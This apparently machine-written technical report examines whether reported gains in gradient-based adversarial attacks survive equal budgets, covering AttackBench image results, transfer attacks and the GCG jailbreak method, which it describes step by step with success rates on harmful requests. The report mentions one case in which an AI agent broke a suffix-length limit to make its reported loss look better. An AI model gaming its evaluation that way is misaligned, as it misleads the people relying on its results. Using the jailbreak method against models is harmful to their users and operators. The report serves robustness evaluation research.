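# Do Reported Advances in Gradient-Based Attacks Hold Up Under Equal Budgets and Implementations?

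## What gradient-based attacks do and what a fair comparison holds equal

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong or unwanted output. In the best-known cases, an image classifier (a model that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes) labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that people can't tell from the original. Similarly, a short run of odd-looking text, added to a request that a language model would normally refuse, can lead it to comply. Researchers call an input that gets past a model's refusals a jailbreak.

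Some people build such inputs to defend a deployed system against real attackers. Others want to know how a model behaves in the worst case, which random testing rarely uncovers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

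A gradient-based attack changes an input using the gradient of the model's loss. The loss is a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. For an image, the gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the direction to move that value to raise the loss. To compute the gradient, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning the ability to read the model's weights and run calculations backwards through them. An attacker without that access can use a transfer attack, which means computing the attack on a different model, the surrogate, and trying the result on the target.

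Dozens of gradient-based attacks exist, and the papers that introduce them regularly report that the new attack beats older ones. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, object that these comparisons use different models, measures, code and amounts of computation. This report examines how much of each reported gain would remain if those were equal.

### Two ways to pose the search

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, an early paper on the phenomenon, treated the search as a problem of distance. The 2013 paper asked for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier assign it to a chosen class. If any wrong class will do, the problem reads:

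minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here x is the original image as a list of d pixel values between 0 and 1, y is its correct label, f gives the model's predicted class, and δ is the change to the image. The last condition ensures that the changed image is valid. ‖δ‖ₚ is the perturbation size, measured in one of several norms: ℓ0 counts the values that changed, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value. Attacks that try to solve this problem are called minimum-norm attacks. One example is the widely used Carlini–Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

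A fixed-budget attack turns the problem round. It sets a maximum perturbation size ε and looks for the change that does the most damage within it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

L is the loss and θ is the model's weights. A common choice for photographs is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each pixel value change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The "budget" in the name is this limit on the change, not a limit on how much computation the attack may use.

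For fixed-budget attacks, researchers report either the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the attack succeeds at size ε, or robust accuracy, the share that the model still gets right. For minimum-norm attacks, they report the mean or median distance. Readers can't directly compare a success rate of 60% at 8/255 with a median distance of 0.03, but researchers can convert between the two kinds of score. They can count how many of a minimum-norm attack's distances fall below ε, or rerun a fixed-budget attack at several values of ε to find the smallest at which it succeeds.

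### One step of an attack on an image

The standard fixed-budget method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its step for the ℓ∞ norm in essentially this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

xₜ is the altered image after t steps. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function throws away the size of each entry and keeps only whether it is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, the step size α, up or down. Π is the projection, which returns the result to the nearest point in the allowed region.

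Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a limit of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, and the projection puts it back at 108. For the ℓ2 norm, attacks usually replace the sign with the gradient scaled to length one, as does APGD, a later version of PGD from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). (The method climbs the loss, in spite of its name. "Descent" refers to the negative of the loss.)

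The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps and often restarts from several random points inside the allowed region, in case one start leads to a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD.

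If they were right in general, a new gradient attack could be only slightly stronger than a well-run PGD, and its main advantage would be speed. But their evidence came from small images (handwritten digits and the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set) and one loss function, and an attack that maximizes a different loss may reach a different result.

### One step of an attack on text

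A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 150,000 entries. An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel, so they must replace it with a different token. The attacker usually leaves the request unchanged and adds a suffix of fixed length, often 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes.

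To search among them, the attacker picks a target sequence of tokens t₁, t₂, … that the model should produce, typically the opening words of a compliant answer. A model that has begun to comply tends to go on. The attack then tries to lower the token-forcing loss:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

x is the whole input, suffix included, and p is the probability that the model assigns to each target token given everything before it. A lower loss means a stronger attack.

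Most later work modifies Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In their configuration, one step runs as follows.

1. The attack writes each suffix token as a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, all zero except for a one at the current token. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors. Each entry estimates how the loss would change if that token took that position.
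2. For every position, the attack shortlists the 256 tokens whose entries promise the largest drop in loss.
3. It samples 512 candidates at random. Each is the current suffix with one token replaced by another from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs a forward pass on every candidate to get the true loss.
5. The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

The fourth stage is needed because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a token swap is a large one, so the estimates can be badly wrong. This stage also uses nearly all the computation. Twenty positions with 256 options each make 5,120 possible swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. The published algorithm does not compare the best candidate with the suffix it replaces, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

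### What a reported advance looks like

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three older methods. GBDA and PEZ search over continuous stand-ins for tokens. AutoPrompt works almost exactly like GCG, but at each step it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Each method ran for 500 steps with 20 tokens and one fixed configuration. The table gives success rates in percent on two open models. In the "exact string" task, the model had to output a given string word for word. In the "harmful request" task, it had to make a reasonable attempt at the request.

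| Method | Vicuna-7B, exact string | Vicuna-7B, harmful request | Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PEZ | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 3 | 45 |
| GCG | 88 | 99 | 57 | 56 |

Many attack papers contain a table like this, with the new method in the bottom row. GCG and AutoPrompt are fairly closely matched, since both evaluate 512 candidates per step. GBDA and PEZ had much smaller budgets. Each worked on 16 suffixes at once, which comes to 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes over 500 steps if each step takes one of each per suffix. GCG made 256,000 forward passes on candidates alone. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GCG used more than ten times as much computation as either. The gap between 0 and 88 is large and may well remain under an equal budget, but running each method for 500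 steps does not establish that it would.

The size of the lead also depends on the task. On Vicuna, GCG beats AutoPrompt by 63 points at exact strings and by 4 at harmful requests. On Llama-2, the leads are 54 and 11. Some of this difference comes from the stricter test of success for exact strings, and some comes from the task itself, in which the attack's tokens make up the whole prompt.

### Five things to hold equal

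A matched comparison gives every method the same threat model, success criterion, quality of implementation, tuning effort and compute budget.

The threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A comparison unfairly favors an attack that may change more, or see more of the model, than its rivals. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and improved attack algorithms under a fixed suffix length. After running out of genuine improvements, one agent turned to tricks that included lengthening the suffix past the limit. The reported training loss fell sharply, with no matching benefit on held-out targets. Some attacks have such different threat models that ranking them makes little sense. *Activation Surgery* (2026), which jailbreaks a model without changing its prompt, gives this as one reason for not comparing its method directly with prompt-based attacks.

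A new attack can appear to improve on an old one just because it is judged by a looser success criterion. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the model's output contains none of a list of stock refusal phrases. A vague or useless answer meets that criterion but would fail a test of whether the answer could help someone do harm. Image papers have a smaller version of this problem. Carlini and colleagues note that only some require the model to have classified the original image correctly, and without that requirement an attack can get credit for mistakes the model was already making.

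Implementation matters because a bug or a poor default setting in the baseline's code makes a new attack look better by comparison. Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack's results can differ greatly between software libraries.

A fair comparison also holds tuning equal. Most attacks have settings the user must choose, such as the step size, and a false gain appears when researchers tune their own method but run the others with default settings. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports that the Carlini–Wagner attack lost almost half its performance when its learning rate (in effect, a step size) was wrong by a factor of ten. PGD was less sensitive, but it also lost a lot when the rate was far too small.

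*Claudini* reports token-forcing losses for GCG and I-GCG, a successor from 2024, averaged over five language models at equal computation. With default settings, GCG reached a loss of 4.43 and I-GCG reached 3.43. After 100 trials of automatic tuning for each method, the losses were 3.26 and 2.51, which narrowed I-GCG's lead from 1.00 to 0.75. Tuning only I-GCG would have given it a lead of 1.92, while tuning only GCG would have put GCG ahead by 0.17.

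An unequal compute budget is the simplest source of false gains, because a method that searches longer has more chances to succeed. *Activation Surgery* raised its success rate on requests about cyberattacks from 39.8% to 69.1% by trying by hand up to three of the companion prompts the method relies on, without changing the method itself. Compute budgets are hard to hold equal because researchers count computation in at least four units.

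### Counting computation

An iteration, one repetition of an attack's main loop, is the easiest unit to report but a poor measure of compute. A PGD iteration takes one forward pass, which computes the model's output and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A GCG iteration in the configuration above takes one of each and then 512 more forward passes. Some image attacks also restart several times or tune their settings automatically inside the loop. Two attacks that both run for 500 iterations can differ in compute by a factor of a hundred.

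Counting forward and backward passes removes most of that distortion, but it still treats a pass through a small model as equal to a pass through a large one, and a pass over 100 tokens as equal to one over 2,000. It also doesn't account for partial passes. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, speed up PGD by reusing a layer's earlier results when its inputs have barely changed since the previous step. They report stronger attacks than the baselines at equal compute, a comparison that can't be made by counting iterations or whole passes.

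Running time determines how long an attacker waits and how much the attacker pays, but it depends on the graphics card, the software and how many inputs the machine processes together. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) say in *Risk Under Pressure* that such choices can change running time by orders of magnitude for the same attack.

They prefer to count floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are elementary arithmetic steps. For a language model with N parameters reading L tokens, a forward pass takes about 2NL FLOPs, and by convention a backward pass takes twice that. Their formula for a GCG step with 128 candidates is (128 + 3) · 2NL, plus the FLOPs used to generate an answer and have a second model judge it. The 3 covers the backward pass and some overhead. The search part of the step therefore takes as much computation as 131 forward passes, but a limit on the number of queries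 would count it the same as sending one ready-made prompt.

FLOPs are also an imperfect measure. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) argues for counting every component of an attack, including judge models, and adds that a look-up table of finished jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack. Similarly, the count omits part of the computation behind methods that start from a prompt someone else has already optimised. Ehghaghi and colleagues also hold that a ranking by FLOPs carries over to time and money, up to a factor that depends on the hardware. This is true only if the attacks use the hardware equally well. A method that evaluates 512 candidates in parallel can use more of a graphics card's capacity than one that must run its steps in sequence, so a ranking by FLOPs can differ from one by time or money.

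### Better algorithms and robust models

Testing whether a new algorithm is better than an old one requires a different experiment from testing whether a model is robust.

An attack can fail on an input because no adversarial example exists there or because the attack missed one, so any single attack gives only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. To tighten the bound, Carlini and colleagues advise running several different attacks, adapting them to the model, and counting an input as broken if any of them breaks it. The attacks in such a test don't need equal budgets. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) goes further and calls it meaningless to cap the attacker's computation artificially, because a model that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

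Ehghaghi and colleagues instead borrow a view from classical computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort needed to break it. In their view, a defender succeeds by making attacks cost more than they are worth. The two positions are closer than they look. Nine extra seconds would deter nobody, though making a large language model a thousand times more expensive to attack might. But even on the second view, evaluators want to find the least expensive attack that works, which again means trying many.

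The five conditions matter when comparing algorithms. Suppose a new attack takes 100 steps to reach the robust accuracy that PGD reaches in 1,000, and each step uses the same compute. The new attack is the better algorithm, but anyone who had already run PGD for 1,000 steps learns nothing new about the model's accuracy under attack. Now suppose an attack uses a hundred times as much compute as PGD and breaks five more images in every hundred. The model is weaker than people thought, but the attack is a better algorithm only if PGD would have broken fewer images with the same compute.

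## Image-classifier attacks compared under one query limit

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to run image attacks on the same models and images, with the same cap on computation. The final version appeared in April 2025. AttackBench covers 20 gradient-based attacks, most of which exist in several versions because library developers have reimplemented them. It includes the original authors' code where available, along with versions from six libraries (AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and TorchAttacks). Counting each norm separately, it includes 102 implementations: 6 for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ1, 42 for ℓ2 and 33 for ℓ∞.

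Of the nine classifiers attacked, five sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and four sort the larger photographs of ImageNet into a thousand. One model in each group has no defense. Most of the others were trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images, a method called adversarial training. The exceptions are two CIFAR-10 models. One has a certified defense, which aims for mathematically provable robustness. The other has an unusual activation function that masks its gradients, which makes them a poor guide to the adversarial examples that exist. Cinà and colleagues included this model to see which attacks could cope with it.

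They attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images. To save computation on ImageNet, they dropped implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, which left 35. (They count 815 experiments in all, although 102 implementations on five models and 35 on four make only 650.)

### The limit of 2,000 passes

Each attack may make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, with forward and backward passes counting equally. To enforce this limit without editing the attacks, Cinà and colleagues wrapped each model in code that an attack uses just as it would use the model. The wrapper counts the passes for each image. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class as the prediction and zero as the gradient, so the attack keeps running but can make no more progress. The wrapper also stores the smallest successful perturbation so far, so an attack's score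 reflects its best result even if its own code would have returned a worse one.

A minimum-norm attack that takes one forward and one backward pass per step gets 1,000 steps. A fixed-budget attack tests only one perturbation size per run, so AttackBench runs it at ten sizes to find the smallest that works. The search starts at a preset size (1/255 for ℓ∞), doubling it after a failure and halving it after a success until it has one size that fails and one that works. It then does a binary search between them.

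Suppose an attack can break an image at any perturbation size above 5.3/255. It fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and succeeds at 8/255. Six tries remain, and each halves the interval between 4/255 and 8/255, so the search ends within about a sixteenth of a brightness level of 5.3/255.

Dividing the 2,000 passes equally among ten perturbation sizes leaves 200 passes, or 100 steps, for each size. If the attack also makes five restarts at each size, each run gets only 20 steps. Splitting the limit across sizes is a reasonable way to compare how well attacks find small perturbations, but it is less informative about how well they do at a single size. Someone who only wants to know a model's accuracy at 8/255 could give PGD all 1,000 steps at that size.

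### The optimality score

The search gives every attack the same kind of result, a distance for each image. From these distances, Cinà and colleagues draw a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. A stronger attack produces a curve that falls sooner, with less area beneath it:

Aₐ = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀

ρₐ(ε) is the model's robust accuracy under attack a at size ε. For comparison, the researchers construct a reference attack by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any implementation found. ε₀ is the size at which this reference has broken every image, and A\* is the area under its curve. The score, which they call optimality, is:

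score(a) = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − Aₐ) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − A\*)

ρ(0) is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area of the rectangle that an attack would leave under its curve if it never succeeded at any size up to ε₀. Such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over the models for each data set and report them as percentages.

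The area can be calculated without integrating. An image counts as robust at every perturbation size below the distance that the attack found, so it adds that distance to the total, up to a maximum of ε₀. If the model classifies all the unaltered images correctly, the area is the average of these capped distances. Here is an invented example with four images and two attacks.

| Image | Distance found by A | Distance found by B | Smallest distance |
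|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The reference breaks the last image at a distance of 4, so ε₀ is 4 and the rectangle has an area of 4. The area for the reference is (1 + 1 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.25. The area for A is 2.5. For B it is 2.75, because the distance of 6 counts as 4. A scores (4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 0.86, and B scores 0.71.

Suppose someone adds an attack C, which finds distances of 1, 1, 2 and 2. These become the new reference, and ε₀ falls to 2. After capping, the areas for A and B are both 1.75, so each scores (2 − 1.75) / (2 − 1.5) = 0.50. A no longer scores higher than B, although neither attack has changed. The score compares each attack with the best results in the pool, and nobody knows how far those are from the true minimum distances.

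A three-point lead in optimality does not mean that an attack breaks three more images in every hundred. Because ε₀ depends on the image hardest to break, a few very robust images can widen the rectangle and push all the scores closer to 100.

### Which attacks lead

The table gives optimality scores for the first, second, third and fifth attacks in each ranking, using each attack's best implementation. The years are as listed by Cinà and colleagues. "Targeted APGD" aims APGD at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

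| Norm and data | First | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, CIFAR-10 | σ-zero (2024), 98.4 | FMN (2021), 85.3 | VFGA (2021), 80.2 | PDPGD (2021), 39.3 |
| ℓ0, ImageNet | σ-zero (2024), 99.8 | FMN (2021), 87.5 | VFGA (2021), 71.2 | PGD-ℓ0 (2019), 39.2 |
| ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | PDPGD (2021), 93.2 | APGD for ℓ1 (2021), 90.9 | FMN (2021), 90.4 | EAD (2018), 70.0 |
| ℓ1, ImageNet | APGD for ℓ1 (2021), 98.0 | PDPGD (2021), 97.3 | Targeted APGD (2020), 94.8 | EAD (2018), 90.7 |
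| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | DDN (2019), 92.9 | APGD (2020), 92.9 | Targeted APGD (2020), 92.2 | FMN (2021), 90.8 |
| ℓ2, ImageNet | DDN (2019), 98.6 | Targeted APGD (2020), 98.1 | BIM (2016), 97.3 | APGD (2020), 95.9 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | Targeted APGD (2020), 97.6 | APGD (2020), 97.5 | BIM (2016), 94.6 | PDPGD (2021), 90.8 |
| ℓ∞, ImageNet | Targeted APGD (2020), 99.2 | PDPGD (2021), 98.2 | FMN (2021), 98.2 | APGD (2020), 97.0 |

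The clearest advance is in ℓ0. This norm counts changed values and has no useful gradient, so σ-zero follows the gradient of a smooth approximation. It beats FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), which enlarges or shrinks the allowed perturbation as it runs, by 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet. But ℓ0 also has the least competition, with only six implementations. When one attack is so far ahead, the reference consists largely of its own results. The score of 98.4 shows that the few other ℓ0 attacks rarely beat σ-zero, but it is little evidence of how close σ-zero comes to the smallest possible perturbations.

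The order of the top two ℓ1 attacks depends on the data set. PDPGD, a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the weight on misclassification as it runs, leads by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 but trails by 0.7 points on ImageNet.

DDN and APGD, published a year apart, tie in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm) uses the gradient only for the direction of its step and sets the size of the perturbation separately. Despite the tie, the two attacks differ widely on some models. DDN scores 88.7 to the original APGD's 81.1 on the model with the certified defense, but 83.2 to APGD's 92.8 on the gradient-masking model. Either attack could have come out ahead with a slightly different choice of models.

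The ℓ∞ results weaken claims of steady progress the most. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), a 2016 attack that is essentially PGD without the random start, scores 94.6 on CIFAR-10, only 3 points behind the leader. Most of that gap comes from the gradient-masking model, where BIM scores 83.5 and targeted APGD scores 94.7. On the other four models, which have ordinary gradients, the averages are 97.5 and 98.3, so the newer attack leads by less than a point. Its main advantage is that it works better when gradients are misleading.

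The gradient-masking model has an even larger effect on FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack from 2020. AdvLib's version scores between 96.6 and 98.4 in ℓ∞ on the other four CIFAR-10 models. It scores only 0.6 on this one because, although it breaks nearly every image, it needs far larger perturbations than its rivals. FAB therefore misses the top five. Without this model, it would come third, just ahead of BIM. An evaluator might well want to penalize an attack that fails this badly on an unusual defense, but the size of the penalty depends on how many such defenses the benchmark includes.

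### The same attack in different libraries

Scores often differ much more between versions of one attack than between leading attacks. The next table gives some of the largest differences. Most of the BIM, FMN and PGD scores are averages of the per-model results in the extended version of the AttackBench paper.

| Attack, norm and data | Higher-scoring version | Lower-scoring version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
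| BIM, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | Foolbox, 88.3 | ART, 22.6 | 66 |
| APGD, ℓ1, CIFAR-10 | Original, 90.9 | ART, 25.6 | 65 |
| APGD, ℓ2, ImageNet | AdvLib, 95.9 | Original, 36.2 | 60 |
| APGD, ℓ∞, ImageNet | AdvLib, 97.0 | Original, 39.1 | 58 |
| FMN, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | AdvLib, 90.8 | Foolbox, 53.9 | 37 |
| PGD, ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | TorchAttacks, 83.0 | AdvLib, 54.7 | 28 |

By comparison, first and fifth place in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 are 2.1 points apart. Researchers with a mediocre ℓ1 attack that scored 60 could have reported that it beat APGD by 34 points if they ran ART's version, or that it lost to APGD by 31 if they ran the original.

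Cinà and colleagues attribute the low ℓ1 score of ART's APGD to its default of five random starts, compared with one in the original. The extra starts use up passes at the first few perturbation sizes, so the attack reaches the limit before it has tried smaller ones. If every start ran for the full 100 steps, one size would take 1,000 passes, and the attack would get through two sizes instead of ten. The default is badly suited to a search over many sizes under a tight limit, but ART's code isn't necessarily wrong, and a user who tested a single size with plenty of computation might see no harm.

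Cinà and colleagues attribute the ImageNet gap between the two versions of APGD to the loss function. The original maximizes cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib uses a ratio of differences between the model's outputs, which does not change if all the outputs grow by the same factor. This may be the cause, but the evidence is thin. They do not report a run that changes only the loss, and on CIFAR-10, where the default losses differ in the same way, the original is ahead of AdvLib's version by 2 points in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. Their results table also lists the two ℓ2 versions on ImageNet as giving similar results, although they are 60 points apart in the text.

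Some versions also do the same calculation less efficiently. To get the gradient of the difference between two outputs, FAB's original code and ART's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack compute a gradient for each output and subtract, which takes two backward passes instead of one. Each step then takes three passes instead of two, so the limit of 2,000 passes allows 666 steps instead of 1,000.

The extended paper lists five outright faults:

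- The original code for BB, an attack that starts from an already misclassified image and moves towards the original, crashes if any of its starting images fails to fool the model.
- DeepFool in TorchAttacks crashes on a batch if one image's label equals the number of classes.
- FAB in TorchAttacks crashes in ℓ1 because the code has no case for that norm.
- JSMA in ART has no untargeted version, so a user can't ask it for just any wrong class.
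- FMN in Foolbox crashes in ℓ0 during the projection step.

The per-model tables suggest that TorchAttacks' APGD failed without crashing. It made one forward pass and no backward passes on every CIFAR-10 model, in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On the undefended model it succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably those that the model already misclassified. By the formula above, it should score 0, but the tables give it between 56 and 71, depending on the model and norm. The definition of the score does not explain this discrepancy. Whatever caused it probably matters less for the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image, but it is a good reason not to rely on the scores of attacks that often fail.

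### What the limit leaves unequal

AttackBench gives every attack the same cap of 2,000 passes but does not tune the attacks for it. Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings to avoid misconfiguring any attack and to make it easy for other researchers to add new ones. The scores therefore measure each algorithm together with its defaults, and some defaults suit 2,000 passes much better than others. Most versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack run for 10,000 steps by default, which the researchers had to cut. The best version averages 81.8 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 11 points behind DDN. This attack is known to be very sensitive to its learning rate, so tuning it for a shorter run might close some of that gap, but these results don't show how much.

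The attacks also do not all use their full allowance. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN took an average of 1,996 passes and targeted APGD took 1,004, yet they finished only 0.7 points apart. In ℓ0, VFGA took 406 passes and σ-zero took 1,998. The ranking might be quite different at a limit of 400 passes. The reference attack combines the results of every implementation, which for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 could mean up to 84,000 passes per image. No single attack scores 100, and Cinà and colleagues take this as a sign that combining attacks would improve evaluations. However, part of the shortfall may only reflect the reference attack's greater computation.

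Attacks that make the same number of passes can take different amounts of time. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, Foolbox's BIM and AdvLib's APGD each made 1,990 passes, but BIM took 1,294 seconds and APGD took 334. Much of the difference comes from the software. During the search over perturbation sizes, each image in a batch soon needs a different size, and only AdvLib lets fixed-budget attacks use different sizes in one run.

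The AttackBench team also had a conflict of interest, since its members had helped to write the attacks that took four of the eight first places. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio co-wrote σ-zero; Pintor, Biggio and Roli co-wrote FMN; and Rony and Ben Ayed co-wrote DDN and wrote AdvLib. The papers that introduced DDN and FMN also used 1,000 steps, so the limit matches the conditions these attacks were designed for.

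Still, the results do not consistently favor the team's own work. APGD, which others developed, leads in ℓ∞. AdvLib's PGD is the weakest of the five ℓ2 versions on CIFAR-10. ALMA, another attack by Rony and Ben Ayed, averages only 76 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, though it leads or ties for the lead on two of the five models. The team has also published its code and results, which makes deliberate favoritism easier to detect. The more plausible worry is that people choose reasonable-looking conditions that happen to suit methods they know well. Only a rerun by others, with tuning and at several query limits, would settle how much this matters.

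### The 2026 follow-up

Cinà and colleagues promised to update their leaderboard as new attacks came out. In August 2025, the project's website, AttackBench, still listed the paper's original totals of 20 attacks and 102 implementations. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a short summary by six of the eight authors, including Cinà and Pintor, recommends σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD based on the same results.

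In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), four of whom are also AttackBench authors, reported new experiments in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They object that AttackBench judges each attack alone, although evaluators usually run several, and that it allows weak attacks as many passes as strong ones. So they asked which combination of attacks does best for a given total number of passes.

Scionis and colleagues combined attacks from a pool of six existing minimum-norm attacks and a new version of APGD that adjusts the perturbation size during a single run instead of starting again at ten sizes. They mostly kept the default settings and again used AdvLib's code. An algorithm starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds passes wherever they raise the optimality score most per pass. The added passes can go to a new attack, a longer run, a random restart or a run aimed at a particular wrong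 class. They built combinations for totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each model and norm.

The ℓ0 result agrees with AttackBench, as σ-zero gets 3,200 of the first 4,000 passes. The ℓ2 result does not, as DDN, which had come first on both data sets, gets no passes at any of the three totals. ALMA gets 1,000 of the first 4,000, and the rest go to the new APGD and to PDGD, which had come fourth on CIFAR-10. DDN may add little to a combination because it finds good perturbations on images where other attacks do too. The models also differ, and the new set does not include the gradient-masking model, on which ALMA had scored 37.6.

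The ℓ0 combination also hints at how much settings can matter. PDPGD had scored only 39.3 for ℓ0 in AttackBench. Scionis and colleagues replaced the operation it uses to set small changes to zero, and the allocation algorithm then gave it 600 passes and FMN 200. The allocation depends on what each attack adds to σ-zero, so this does not prove that PDPGD is now stronger than FMN. But it does suggest that PDPGD's earlier score was partly due to a poor default.

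Scionis and colleagues compared their combinations with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks from the 2020 paper that introduced APGD. AutoAttack is the usual standard for ranking defenses. Over the whole range of perturbation sizes, the 12,000-pass combinations match or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison somewhat favors the combinations, because optimality is measured against results from the same pool of attacks used to build them. The researchers also had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from ten perturbation sizes.

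They also compared robust accuracy at the single perturbation size that AutoAttack's users normally test. This favors AutoAttack, which was designed for one size at a time. In ℓ2, even the 4,000-pass combination is at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models. On seven CIFAR-10 models, it used fewer passes per image than AutoAttack, which used between about 5,900 and 7,000, and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.1 to 0.8 points. But its larger gains, of 2.5 to 3.5 points, came on three ImageNet models where it used more passes than AutoAttack, which used between 2,200 and 3,200.

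In ℓ∞, the most widely studied norm, the newer method has no advantage at the standard perturbation size. With 12,000 passes, the combination matches or beats AutoAttack on only 5 of the 13 models and leaves robust accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack does. AutoAttack needed at most 6,700 passes on any model.

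## Transfer attacks compared at equal running time and against simple baselines

In AttackBench, every attack had white-box access to its target model. A transfer attack gets no feedback from its target, so it uses a surrogate model to look for a change that fools both. Extra computation helps less reliably than in a white-box attack, because more steps can make an image better at fooling the surrogate but worse at fooling the target.

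### Success on the surrogate and on the target

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed attacks on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and tested them on 12 other models, some of them defended. The single-step fast gradient sign method fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of images. I-FGSM, the usual name in this literature for the Basic Iterative Method, took ten smaller steps and fooled it on 99.6%. But I-FGSM fooled VGG-16, another classifier, on only 36.5% of images, compared with 54.6% for the single-step method, and its average over the 12 models was 21.7%, compared with 28.7%. The ten-step attack had overfitted to ResNet-50, exploiting quirks that the other models did not share.

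In *SoK*, a survey of attacks by people who can't see inside the target, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) found no measurement on the surrogate that reliably showed when to stop an attack. In their targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target was still low and later rose much further. Against a target with adversarial training, success peaked after about ten iterations, although the loss on the surrogates kept improving until the end of the run.

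### How transfer attacks try to generalize

Most transfer attacks start from I-FGSM and change one part of it.

Momentum attacks keep a running total of past gradients, so that one unusual gradient can't turn the search in a poor direction. MI-FGSM, from 2018, replaces the gradient in each step with

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

and moves each pixel value according to the sign of gₜ₊₁. The decay factor μ is usually 1, which gives every past gradient the same weight.

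Attacks that use input augmentation alter the image before computing the gradient, in ways that should not change what it shows. DI (diverse inputs) resizes the image at random and pads the edges, TI shifts it, SI scales its pixel values, and Admix blends in a little of another image. An attack can also average gradients over several altered copies, but each copy requires another forward and backward pass.

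A third family changes the loss or the backward calculation instead of the image or the surrogate. SGM, for instance, takes more of the gradient from a network's skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. NAA targets the internal features that matter most to the surrogate's decision, rather than the surrogate's final output.

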